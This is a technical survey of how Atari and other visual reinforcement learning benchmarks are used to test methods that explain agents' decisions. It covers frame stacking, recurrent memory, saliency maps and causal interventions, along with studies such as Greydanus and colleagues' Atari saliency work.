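# Atari and other visual control benchmarks as tests of methods that explain reinforcement learning agents

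## How an agent plays from the screen, and what it means to explain it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agent acts in an environment. In a visual control benchmark, the environment is a video game or similar simulation, and the agent has to play from the picture on the screen. The best-known such benchmark is a large set of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

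Researchers also use these games to test methods for explaining why a trained agent did what it did. Many of these explanations attribute an action to something the agent received a moment earlier, something it had stored, or something that was about to happen. How well a game can support such an explanation depends a good deal on how the picture reaches the agent, so this section covers that first.

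### A Pong agent

Pong is table tennis with two paddles and a ball. The agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and the game's own program moves the left one. A side scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins.

Most Atari research runs on the Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which is software wrapped around an emulator of the console. ALE gives the agent an observation (by default one screen image), accepts a joystick action and returns a reward, typically the change in score since the last frame. In Pong the reward is therefore +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and in all the agents discussed here it is a neural network.

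Rewards in Pong come late. The stroke that wins a point happens well before the ball leaves the far side of the screen, and training has to connect the two. The usual device is a value estimate, a prediction of the reward still to come. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discounted return is then

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

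and $Q(s,a)$ stands for the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.90 of a point today.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate $Q$ directly from pixels. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, has one output for each action, and the policy is simply to take the action with the highest output. During training the agent also picks random actions some of the time, so that it meets situations its current policy would avoid. It stores each step (situation, action, reward, next situation) and learns from random samples of the store. Each update moves $Q(s,a)$ a little towards

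$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation $s'$. Repeated often enough, this carries the cost of a lost point backwards from the moment the ball goes past the paddle to the moves that let it through. The trained agent beat the built-in opponent by 20 points on average. An expert human player lost by 3 and a random player by 20.4.

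An agent's value estimates can look like an explanation of its play. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis and colleagues (2015) tracked these estimates through a Pong rally in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. As the agent began to move its paddle towards the ball, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9. They interpreted this as the network's estimate that "down" would lose the point. After the agent returned the ball, the values rose until the ball reached the left edge.

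A DQN uses these numbers to choose its action, so anything that changes them can change its behaviour. Many later agents have an actor-critic design, with one output that gives the probability of each action and another that estimates value. The value output guides training but plays no direct part in choosing a move. Evidence about what affects such an agent's value estimate therefore does not by itself show what affects its actions, although the two outputs usually share most of the network.

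### From the console to the network

The console draws a picture 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in up to 128 colours, 60 times a second. To reduce the computation, Mnih and colleagues in 2013 converted each image to grey, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square around the playing area. Two further preprocessing steps matter more for questions about time.

With frame skipping, the agent chooses an action on every fourth screen frame and the emulator repeats that action until the next choice, which gives 15 decisions a second. Mnih and colleagues had to use every third frame in Space Invaders, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible with a skip of four. An object that anyone watching the game can see may be missing from everything the network receives, which is a good reason to judge an explanation against the network's input rather than the video.

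A single Pong screen shows where the ball is but not which way it is travelling, and the right action depends on both. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the current observation does not contain everything needed to choose well. The usual remedy is frame stacking, which gives the network the last four processed images as one block of 84 by 84 by 4 numbers, so that the input also contains information about motion. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) examined the 49 games then in common use and could not identify one that was still partially observable given four frames.

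Later versions of the pipeline add frame pooling, which merges two successive screen frames into one. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that televisions of the 1970s glowed for a moment after each image, so programmers could draw an object on only every other frame without a visible gap. An agent that sampled single frames could miss the object. The pipeline has hardly changed since. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same action repeat of four, pooling over two frames and stack of four frames.

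Such an input covers about a quarter of a second of play or less. If the newest screen frame in the stack is frame 0 and the skip is four, the other three are frames −4, −8 and −12. The newest and oldest are 12 screen frames apart, which is 12/60 = 0.2 seconds at 60 frames a second. Pooling adds one earlier frame, which extends the window to about 0.22 seconds. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives the history as 16 frames, or about 0.27 seconds, because it counts all four frames that each image stands for.

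This strictly limits what can explain the behaviour of an agent without memory. If the Pong agent hit the ball half a second ago, that hit can affect its current move only through its effects on the screen, mainly the ball's position and direction. The input also excludes the agent's own earlier actions, except as movements of the paddle. The four-frame rule has exceptions, such as *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, which adds a fifth frame for one phase of training on the game Montezuma's Revenge. That frame comes from the moment the agent last received a reward, which can be much earlier.

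### Agents with memory

A recurrent agent carries a memory vector from one step to the next. At each step, the network uses the new observation and the old vector to produce an action and update the vector, so an observation from long ago can in principle still affect what the agent does.

Hausknecht and Stone built a recurrent agent by changing DQN as little as they could. They replaced the first fully connected layer after the image-processing layers with an LSTM, a recurrent layer, and fed the network one frame at a time instead of four. To force the agent to rely on memory, they made Flickering Pong, in which the whole screen goes blank at each step with probability one half. The agent still played well, though its image-processing layers could never compare two frames. Individual LSTM units responded most strongly to events such as the agent missing the ball or the ball bouncing off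 a paddle or a wall. The agent was trained on stretches of ten steps, which, with four frames per step, span 0.6 seconds from the oldest frame to the newest. Its memory could last longer during play, but training did not directly reward this.

On nine ordinary games, Hausknecht and Stone found that memory was roughly as good as stacking frames overall, though results varied widely by game. The recurrent agent beat DQN 2,875 to 519 on Frostbite but lost 3,269 to 6,923 on Beam Rider. By contrast, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that their recurrent agents played badly when given only the current frame and improved as more frames were stacked. The two groups used different training algorithms and recurrent layers, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Many recurrent agents also receive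 stacked frames, so past frames can affect the action through both the stack and the memory vector. Researchers have to hold one fixed to learn anything about the other.

### Saliency maps and interventions

The most common explanation of a screen-playing agent is a saliency map, a heat map that shows how much each part of the image affects the network's output. One method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would respond to a very small change in that pixel. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues found gradient maps generally poor in quality and used perturbation instead. They blurred a small region of the image, ran the network again and measured how much the output changed. If blurring the ball changes the Pong agent's output a lot and blurring the score display barely changes it,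 the map is bright on the ball and dark on the score.

Blurring the ball is a pixel intervention. It changes the image the agent receives but not the game itself, so the ball still bounces as it would have. A state intervention changes the game's variables, here the ball's stored coordinates. The game then draws the new image, and play continues from the altered position.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) explain why the difference matters in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. The game turns its internal state into pixels by a fixed process, and the network learned only from images that process can produce. The process can't produce a Pong screen with a grey smudge in place of the ball. The network still returns an output for such a screen, but that output may reveal little about how the network handles real screens. People also explain the game in terms of balls and paddles, and a change in pixels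 need not correspond to any change in those objects.

State interventions have their own weakness, which is that a change meant to alter one thing alters others too. Atrey and colleagues describe this with the term "fat-hand", borrowed from the causal modelling literature. Moving the ball in Pong, for example, also changes its distance from the paddle and the time the paddle has to reach it. Frame stacking adds another difficulty because, just after an experimenter moves the ball, the three older images in the stack still show it on its former path, so the ball appears to jump. The stack stays inconsistent until the old images have left it, unless the experimenter rebuilds the history as well.

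Atari suits such experiments because researchers can inspect the game itself. The console has 128 bytes of working memory, and ALE can save and restore the complete state of a game, so a researcher can run the same moment twice, once with a change and once without. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) contrasts the console, whose every operation is known, with the trained network, for which nobody has an independent account of its decisions that could be used to check a heat map. Such a check would test the heat map's fidelity, which is how well it matches what the network computes, not how plausible it looks to a person.

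### Prediction and intervention as tests of cause

This literature uses two notions of cause. The economist Clive Granger proposed a predictive notion, in which X causes Y if knowing X's past improves predictions of Y. In the interventional notion, associated mainly with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, X causes Y if setting X to a different value from outside, while leaving everything else to run as before, changes Y.

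A thought experiment separates them. Suppose Pong is deterministic, so the same start and the same actions always give the same game. ALE originally worked this way, and Machado and colleagues note that an agent could score highly there with an open-loop policy, a memorised sequence of actions that does not depend on the screen. They therefore recommended sticky actions, which add some randomness. Two agents play this deterministic Pong from the same start. The tracker looks at the ball and moves accordingly. The replayer repeats the moves the tracker made in an earlier game, whatever the screen shows, so its game is identical to the tracker's, frame for frame.

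Suppose the moves repeat in the order up, stay, down, stay, with the ball in the upper half of the screen before each "up" and in the lower half before each "down". An analyst who predicts each move from the previous one is always right after "up" or "down" and right half the time after "stay", for an overall accuracy of 75 per cent. Adding the ball's position makes every prediction correct, so the ball counts as a cause of the moves under Granger's test. This result applies to both agents because their recordings are identical. But hiding the ball changes only the tracker's moves, so the test gave the wrong result for the replayer.

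Adding the step number to the prediction does not solve the problem. The step number alone predicts every move, so the ball adds nothing, and the conclusion reverses for both agents, which makes it wrong about the tracker. No analysis of the recordings can tell the two agents apart, because they differ in what they would do if the screen were different.

Some published methods combine the two approaches. Shi and colleagues take their definition of cause from Granger, but they measure how much a part of the input contributes by running the agent with that part removed, which is a pixel intervention. It is therefore safer to classify a method by what the experimenters changed and what they held fixed than by its label.

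### Three kinds of temporal causal claim

A temporal causal claim attributes an agent's action to an earlier observation, a stored memory or an expected later event. Each of these requires different evidence, so this report separates them below, using working categories rather than an established taxonomy.

"The agent moved up because the last few frames showed the ball rising" is a claim about the contents of the network's input. A researcher can test it by giving the network two stacks of frames with the same newest image, one in which the ball arrived there from below and one in which it arrived from above. If the chosen action differs, the older frames caused the difference. Both stacks can come from real play, so the test doesn't require unfamiliar inputs.

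Blanking out one old frame is a weaker test. Any two of the four images are enough to show the ball's direction, so even an agent that depends on motion may choose the same action when one frame is missing. Shi and colleagues partly addressed this problem by masking frames both singly and in combination. However, they measured the effect on the agent's score, which can also fall because the network performs poorly on images unlike any it met in training.

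If the screen in Flickering Pong has been blank long enough that the ball is no longer in the input, and a recurrent agent still moves its paddle to the right place, the natural explanation is that it stored the ball's path. This explanation cannot apply to an agent without memory.

Hausknecht and Stone found a unit that responds to bounces, which shows that the memory vector contains the information but not that the action depends on it. A stronger experiment would pause two games, one with the ball heading up and the other with it heading down, at a step where the screen is blank, so that the current inputs are identical. The experimenter would then copy the memory vector from the first game into the second. If the paddle in the second game now goes where the first game's ball was heading, something in the memory caused the move. But the vector holds many things at once, so attributing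 the effect to the ball's path requires changing that part and little else. Resetting the memory to zero is easier but much less informative because, as with a grey smudge, the network may never have been in that condition in mid-game.

**A later event.** "The agent moved up in order to return the ball" is the most natural of the three claims to make and the hardest to support. The return happens after the paddle moves, so it cannot cause the move. The claim can mean two other things. Moves like this one may have led to reward during training, so the updates made them more likely. Or the network may now compute something that represents the coming return, and its choice may depend on that representation. The first is true of almost any competent agent and explains little about what happens inside the network on a given move. The expected return is a cause of this particular action only in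 the second case.

A value estimate doesn't show that an agent expects a specific event. In the 2015 rally, the −0.9 for "down" helps a DQN choose its action, but this single number is equally consistent with a network that represents the ball going past the paddle and one that has learned to give "down" low values on screens like this. DQN doesn't build a model of the game that it could run forward, so its design gives no reason to favour the first explanation, although a network might still learn to predict later events by itself. To show that the agent expects the event, researchers would need to find a representation of it inside the network before the agent acts, then change that representation while keeping the screen the same, and see the agent switch to an action that suits the changed expectation.

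## Which environments are used and why

Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment to compare learning algorithms. Researchers who explain agents later adopted it, along with the existing trained agents, settings and conventions. Some of those conventions limit what an explanation of an Atari agent can establish about time.

### How Atari became the standard

ALE was originally meant to measure general competence. A program can play one game well because its designers know that game, so ALE puts dozens of games behind one interface, and researchers expect a single method to do well on as many as possible. Machado and colleagues give three reasons Atari games suit this aim: the games vary a great deal, people find them interesting and hard, and outsiders designed them, so researchers could not shape the tasks to fit their own methods.

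Pong and Seaquest were not designed to make a player remember one particular thing for a known length of time, which is a drawback for testing explanations. A researcher who wants such a task has to alter a game, as Hausknecht and Stone did when they blanked the screen in Pong.

The deep Q-network turned ALE from one test platform among several into the usual one. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues trained agents on seven games with the same network design and settings throughout. They beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. The 2015 version covered 49 games. Two of its developers, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that it outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them. On more than half, it also reached over 75 per cent of the level of a professional human player, on the scale

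$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}.$$

With the 2013 Pong scores (20 for the agent, −3 for the human, −20.4 for random play), this formula gives about 232 per cent.

According to Machado and colleagues, hundreds of papers had used ALE by 2017. Its popularity had begun to give researchers another reason to choose it. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) justifies its use of ALE by saying that most reinforcement learning publications since ALE's release had used it, so new results needed it for comparison.

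Machado and colleagues found that some groups ended a training episode when the agent lost a life and others only when the game was over, so the comparisons were less exact than they looked. They note that agents trained until the game is over often struggle to learn what losing a life means. The explanation "It moved to avoid losing a life" could therefore be true of one Breakout agent and false of another, even if the two play equally well.

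### Shared agents, gaze recordings and memory labels

Most of the computation in Atari research goes into training. Agents are usually trained for 200 million frames, which is about 38 days of continuous play. Researchers who only want to explain an agent can use one that someone else has trained. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2019) provides a collection of trained agents and software for comparing them. Maier and colleagues credit this work with industrialising the comparison of agents, but add that it did not advance the problem of validating explanations.

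Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded people's eye movements and joystick actions in 20 games for the *Atari-HEAD* dataset. Researchers can compare an agent's saliency map with where people looked. A close match makes the map plausible but does not establish its fidelity to the agent, because people and networks may play the same game in different ways. Maier and colleagues make this objection to an earlier eye-tracking comparison, which they say checked the maps against human behaviour rather than the machine's own computation.

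*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) introduced AtariARI, which is more useful for causal questions. It labels the console's memory in 22 games, including, for instance, the byte that holds the ball's horizontal position. With these labels, a researcher can check whether a network's internal activity encodes the ball's position, or confirm that an intervention moved the ball but not the paddle. Because the labels describe only the game, they don't show whether the agent uses the position. Later tools include OCAtari, which gives access to the objects in a game, and *HackAtari* (2024), which supplies altered versions of the games.

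### Other visual environments

Procgen is a set of 16 games that generate new levels from a random seed, which makes it hard for an agent to succeed by memorising a route. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent trained on CoinRun, one of these games.

In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The screen shows every wall, box and target, so the best move never depends on what happened earlier. It can depend on events many moves ahead, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. Sokoban is therefore much better suited to testing claims about what an agent expects to happen than claims about its earlier observations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used it to test claims about what an agent expects.

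DeepMind Control is a set of tasks, run on the MuJoCo physics engine, in which an agent must make simulated bodies balance, swing or walk. Shi and colleagues left MuJoCo out of their experiments because its usual observations are lists of numbers that contain all the important information. A single camera image doesn't show how fast the limbs are moving, so an agent that receives images instead needs at least two. In *Look Where You Look!*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such images, using saliency maps to steer training towards the relevant pixels.

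Driving simulators come closer to the tasks for which people most want explanations. The simplest is CarRacing, where the agent sees a track from above. Gauges below the track show the car's speed and steering, so a single image contains information about motion that a single Pong screen does not. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) uses CarRacing with an agent that selects a few patches of the image and acts on those alone. Duckietown gives the agent the forward camera of a small robot in a model town. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses Duckietown, and the same group later built their temporal method on its idea. CARLA simulates city traffic. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020) trains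 a CARLA agent that can also draw a map of its surroundings from its internal state. In city traffic, a pedestrian may walk behind a parked van and stay out of sight for a second or more. The standard Atari input covers about 0.2 seconds, so an agent with that input and no memory could not take the pedestrian into account.

Three-dimensional worlds can have much longer gaps between observation and action than most Atari games. In ViZDoom, based on the 1993 shooting game Doom, the player sees only what lies ahead, and a medical kit passed in a corridor may matter a minute later. *DRLViz* (2020), by Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, presents a visual tool for examining the memory vector of a recurrent agent in this game. Experimenters also have more to hold fixed in three-dimensional worlds. Moving one car in the driving simulator CARLA, for example, can change what it hides, the shadow it casts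 and how the traffic around it behaves.

| Environment | What the agent observes | What is random | Can researchers read or set the hidden state? | How far back a good action depends on the past | An explanation study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Game screen | Almost nothing in the original ALE; sticky actions add some | Both, through console memory and saved states | Usually about 0.2 seconds | Atrey and colleagues |
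| Procgen | Game screen | Level layout | Saving and restoring is simple; moving one object takes extra tools | Little in most games | Hilton and colleagues |
| Sokoban | Whole puzzle | Level layout | Both, easily | Not at all | Bush and colleagues |
| Duckietown | Forward camera | Starting position; optionally lighting and camera | Both | Motion, and objects that have left the view | Shi and colleagues' 2020 study |
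| CarRacing | Track from above, with gauges | Track layout | Both, in the program's variables | Little | Tang and colleagues |
| CARLA | Car's cameras and other sensors | Traffic and pedestrians, unless seeded | Both, through its programming interface | Seconds, when something blocks the view | Chen and colleagues |
| ViZDoom | First-person view | Items and enemies, depending on the map | Reading is direct; setting mostly needs map scripts | From a moment to a whole episode | Jaunet and colleagues |
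| DeepMind Control, from pixels | Camera image of a body | Starting pose | Both | Two or three frames | Bertoin and colleagues |

The column on the past describes what each task requires. A trained agent may ignore useful history or depend on history it does not need, and only an experiment on that agent can show whether it does either.

### The reasons researchers give

Shi and colleagues explain more fully than most why they chose visual tasks. They say images are easier to manipulate for particular purposes, and most of the methods they wanted to compare with theirs work only on images. They add that visual tasks are generally partially observable, which makes it convenient to check whether decisions depend on earlier frames.

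Of these reasons for choosing an environment, only partial observability bears directly on temporal causes. Comparison with rival methods would be just as necessary in a game where the past never mattered. Ease of manipulation helps with any test that changes the input, though researchers can also easily create images the game could never produce.

A single Atari screen hides little, mostly the direction and speed of moving objects. Even that information may be unnecessary. In *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback*, Kolonin (2026) wrote a simple Breakout player that moves according to the ball's position. It averaged 553 points over 100 games, out of a maximum of 864. Kolonin then recorded its play and had a second agent choose actions by looking up the most similar recorded situation. That agent averaged 544, although its lookup used just one state,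 containing the horizontal positions of the ball and paddle, the latest feedback and the last action.

Kolonin's agents could act on every screen frame, and an agent that decides only 15 times a second may gain more from knowing the ball's direction. Still, a high score in Breakout is poor evidence that an agent uses the past. Games in which an agent without history plays badly are better for testing claims about an agent's use of the past.

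Determinism is the other reason for choosing a game that affects the test itself. Atrey and colleagues chose Breakout and Amidar partly because both are deterministic, which they say makes interpretations of the network's choices somewhat more stable. If an experimenter changes one thing and the game then goes differently, chance events inside the game can't be the cause. Shi and colleagues also depend on determinism. They start two games from the same point, give the agent the full image in one and only the supposedly causal parts in the other, and measure how far the two runs diverge. In a game with random events, the runs would diverge even if the explanation were perfect.

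The trouble is that determinism can also favour open-loop play, which Machado and colleagues measured with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions and follows the best one found so far. In deterministic Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for a deep Q-network. They then turned on sticky actions. If the agent chooses $a_t$, the action the game executes is

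$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma,\end{cases}$$

and they set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. The Brute fell to 148 points while the deep Q-network scored 687, practically unchanged.

A sensible compromise is to train with sticky actions and run each pair of test games with the same random seed, so that the same delays occur in both. Sticky actions slightly complicate questions about time, because what happens next depends partly on the last action the game executed. The screen may not show that action, so an agent can have a legitimate reason to use its recent past.

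The remaining reasons are practical. Kolonin chose Breakout as one of the most popular environments in OpenAI Gym, a widely used library of tasks, and ran the whole study on two laptops in about six weeks. Because such studies need little hardware or time, small groups can run them and others can repeat them. Neither these modest requirements nor the supply of ready-trained agents makes Breakout a better environment for finding temporal causes.

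### How common Atari still is

Shi and colleagues called ALE a widely used benchmark for interpreting reinforcement learning in 2021, and an earlier survey of saliency maps by Atrey and colleagues had already collected 46 interpretive claims from 11 papers. An exact figure for the share of current research that uses Atari is harder to give. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024, but classifies them by what a method explains and how, not by environment. Its bibliography includes papers on Atari saliency maps alongside others on aircraft separation, drone navigation and heating control. Atari is therefore prominent in research on agents that play from the screen, but not in explainable reinforcement learning as a whole.

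Researchers use a common set of games and can rank agents by their scores, but they have no equivalent measure for explanations. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found no widely accepted way to evaluate explanations. As an example of what a shared method could offer, it pointed to a driving platform by Shen and colleagues that puts different explainable agents through the same scenario. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also called for standard benchmarks. Only 12 of the 49 papers it covered included user studies, and it warned that people's belief in an explanation is no substitute for accuracy. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) built XRL-Bench, a benchmark specifically for comparing explanation methods.

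Atari has nevertheless remained a default. Kolonin cites a 2025 study by Pivovarov and Shumsky that tested an interpretable learner on Pong and Breakout, and his own 2026 evaluation uses only Breakout. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested *ReShap* on two Atari games and one task built on the Box2D physics engine because they wanted to show that an approach similar to SILVER, an earlier method, could handle images and larger sets of actions. SILVER had worked on simple control problems with a few numbers as input and two possible actions.

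ReShap replaces a trained network with a simpler model that people can read. Qian and colleagues run the agent for 1,000 episodes and record each situation and the action it chose. An image-processing network condenses each stack of four frames into 16 numerical features. Qian and colleagues then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to predict the agent's action from these features. Decision trees generally did best.

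To measure how much each feature contributes, they use Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. If $N$ is the set of $n$ features and $v(C)$ is the policy's expected output when only the features in $C$ are known, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in output from learning that feature, taken over every possible order of learning the features. With 16 features, an exact calculation must consider 32,768 subsets for each feature. It would be infeasible for the 28,224 pixel values in the original stack.

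The compression that makes Shapley values practical to compute removes most of the information about time. One feature can combine pixels from all four frames, so researchers cannot tell from a large Shapley value whether the newest frame or an older one mattered. They could find out by changing a single frame and tracing the effect through the features to the action.

The choice of game and agent needs checking before any explanation begins. Qian and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms on Ms. Pac-Man, a game with moving ghosts, a changing maze and nine available actions. The agent trained with one of these algorithms, A2C, took the same action throughout the recorded games, so its Shapley values were close to zero. A one-line rule naming that action would agree perfectly with the agent's recorded behaviour, even though no observation, past or present, had affected what the agent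 did.

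## Saliency maps on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders

Most trained agents respond to the screen, and researchers usually draw saliency maps to find out which parts of it matter. The best-known maps of Atari agents come from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, in which Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on six games and used the maps to work out what each agent was doing. Later researchers reused these agents, tested some of the paper's claims and measured the method's fidelity.

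### Blurring one part of the screen

All six agents have the same recurrent design. At each step, the network receives one greyscale image of 80 by 80 pixels. Four layers process the image, and an LSTM layer of 256 units combines the result with the memory vector from the previous step. The last layer produces a value estimate and one number, or logit, per action. A softmax function turns the logits $z_a$ into probabilities, $e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$.

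To score the region around pixel $(i,j)$ at step $t$, Greydanus and colleagues first make a blurred copy $A(I_t)$ of the whole image $I_t$. They then build a mask $M(i,j)$ with values between 0 and 1, highest at the chosen pixel and fading with a standard deviation of five pixels. The mask mixes the two images:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is blurred near $(i,j)$ and sharp everywhere else. If the ball is there, its pixels spread out, which leaves its exact position less certain. A grey square would remove the ball more thoroughly but would also add edges and a colour that were not in the picture.

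Next they run the network on the original and on the altered image. If $\pi_u$ stands for the list of logits, the saliency score is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2,$$

half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. They repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 locations, and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the screen. A second map uses the squared change in the value estimate.

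The policy maps use logits because maps based on the probabilities were less sharp. However, the score also includes changes that add the same amount to every logit, which leave all the probabilities the same. A region can therefore be bright on the policy map without affecting how likely any action is.

The formula also settles what the map can show about time. $I_{1:t}$ is the whole sequence of images up to step $t$, and the altered sequence $I'_{1:t}$ differs from it only in the last image, which is blurred near $(i,j)$. All the earlier images are the same in both sequences, so the network starts step $t$ with the same memory vector $h_{t-1}$ in both. If $f$ is one step of the network, the score is really

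$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(I_t, h_{t-1}) - f(\Phi(I_t,i,j), h_{t-1}) \rVert^2.$$

This expression holds the memory fixed, so the score can't measure how much the memory contributed. If the Pong agent has stored the ball's path and needs little from the newest image, blurring the ball barely changes the logits. The ball then looks as dark on the map as it would if the agent ignored it, even though earlier images of the ball determined the move. A bright ball is also ambiguous, because the network may be comparing the ball's current position with a stored one.

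Greydanus and colleagues knew about this limit and tested memory separately. They shrank the LSTM's internal state by 1 per cent and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, but there was no clear pattern in Space Invaders. They called the result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the whole memory by the same proportion also can't show which stored item mattered.

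### The claims about each game

The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps, in which the agent's own paddle was bright as the ball approached and almost everything else, including the ball, was dark. After the winning shot, only the ball was bright. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of actions, and that it had overfitted to this particular opponent.

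The dark ball is weak evidence for this claim, though it may be true. The ball would be dark both for an agent that replays a fixed sequence and for one that follows the ball closely and remembers its path. Changing the ball's course would distinguish the two. The bright ball after the shot is also hard to interpret as a reason for acting, since, as they note, neither paddle can affect the outcome by then. It more likely reflects the value estimate, which should depend on whether the ball is about to pass the opponent.

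In Space Invaders, it had been unclear whether the agent sprayed shots at dense groups of aliens or picked individual targets. The policy map highlighted one alien before the agent fired at it, and the value map then highlighted the same alien. "Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" describes the value map's response as anticipation of the coming reward. The maps do suggest that the agent aimed rather than sprayed, but anticipation is a stronger claim, which a value estimate alone can't support.

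In Breakout, players can score quickly by tunnelling, which means sending the ball repeatedly at one part of the brick wall until it breaks through and bounces around above the wall. Greydanus and colleagues found that the agent seemed to enter a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. They had expected likely tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game. In their example, the far left of the wall was dark on the value map at first, became bright 20 frames later and stayed bright for the next 70.

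This evidence comes from the part of the network that estimates value, which doesn't choose the moves. A thin patch of wall means more points are coming, so a good value estimate should reflect that whether or not the agent is steering the ball towards the patch. Atrey and colleagues later tested the tunnelling explanation by rearranging the bricks in the game itself.

Greydanus (2017) recalled on his website that all three agents turned out to be doing something different from what the group had guessed before looking at the maps. So the maps changed the group's opinions, though this doesn't show that the new opinions were right.

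The other three agents, trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro, never reached human scores, and Greydanus and colleagues used their saliency maps for debugging. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors they had cleared of dots rather than the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost earned zero reward, not a penalty. The agents' failure to avoid ghosts supports this explanation independently of the maps. In Enduro, a racing game, the map highlighted the distant mountains when it should have highlighted the car ahead.

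### Extra pixels that give away the answer

Greydanus and colleagues ran one experiment with a known right answer. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, with one pixel lit to mark the most likely action of a strong expert agent. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices. An agent could do this by using the hint and ignoring the game, so the hint was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task depends on. Control agents were trained the same way, but their extra pixels had random values.

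After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. In all three games, however, the hint pixels were bright in the saliency maps of the agents trained with real hints but not in those of the control agents.

This is good evidence that the method can find a strong cue in the current image. Maier and colleagues point out that it is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that they had added the important feature themselves. The test also doesn't show whether the method can find earlier cues, because the hint for each action is on the screen when the agent acts. If the hint appeared five steps early and then vanished, a recurrent agent could remember it and act on it, but a map made at the moment of action would be dark where the hint had been, because there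 would be nothing left to blur.

In a user study, 31 students at Oregon State University watched videos of the same hint-reading and control agents playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, the students said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
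| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of people who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. The students also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the hint-reading agent, 67.7 per cent chose the ball when they had only the video, and the same share chose the hint pixels once they had the map. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing, though it seems unlikely that this alone would have led so many people to the hint pixels. The study shows that people can read such a map when it is right, but it didn't test whether they would notice a misleading one.

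### Isolating the chosen action

A saliency score that adds up changes across all actions can be misleading about a single action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) criticised the earlier maps for this and proposed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). Its main example is a chess position in which removing the white queen makes every move worse by about the same amount. The queen matters a great deal to the value of the position but doesn't explain why the program preferred one particular move.

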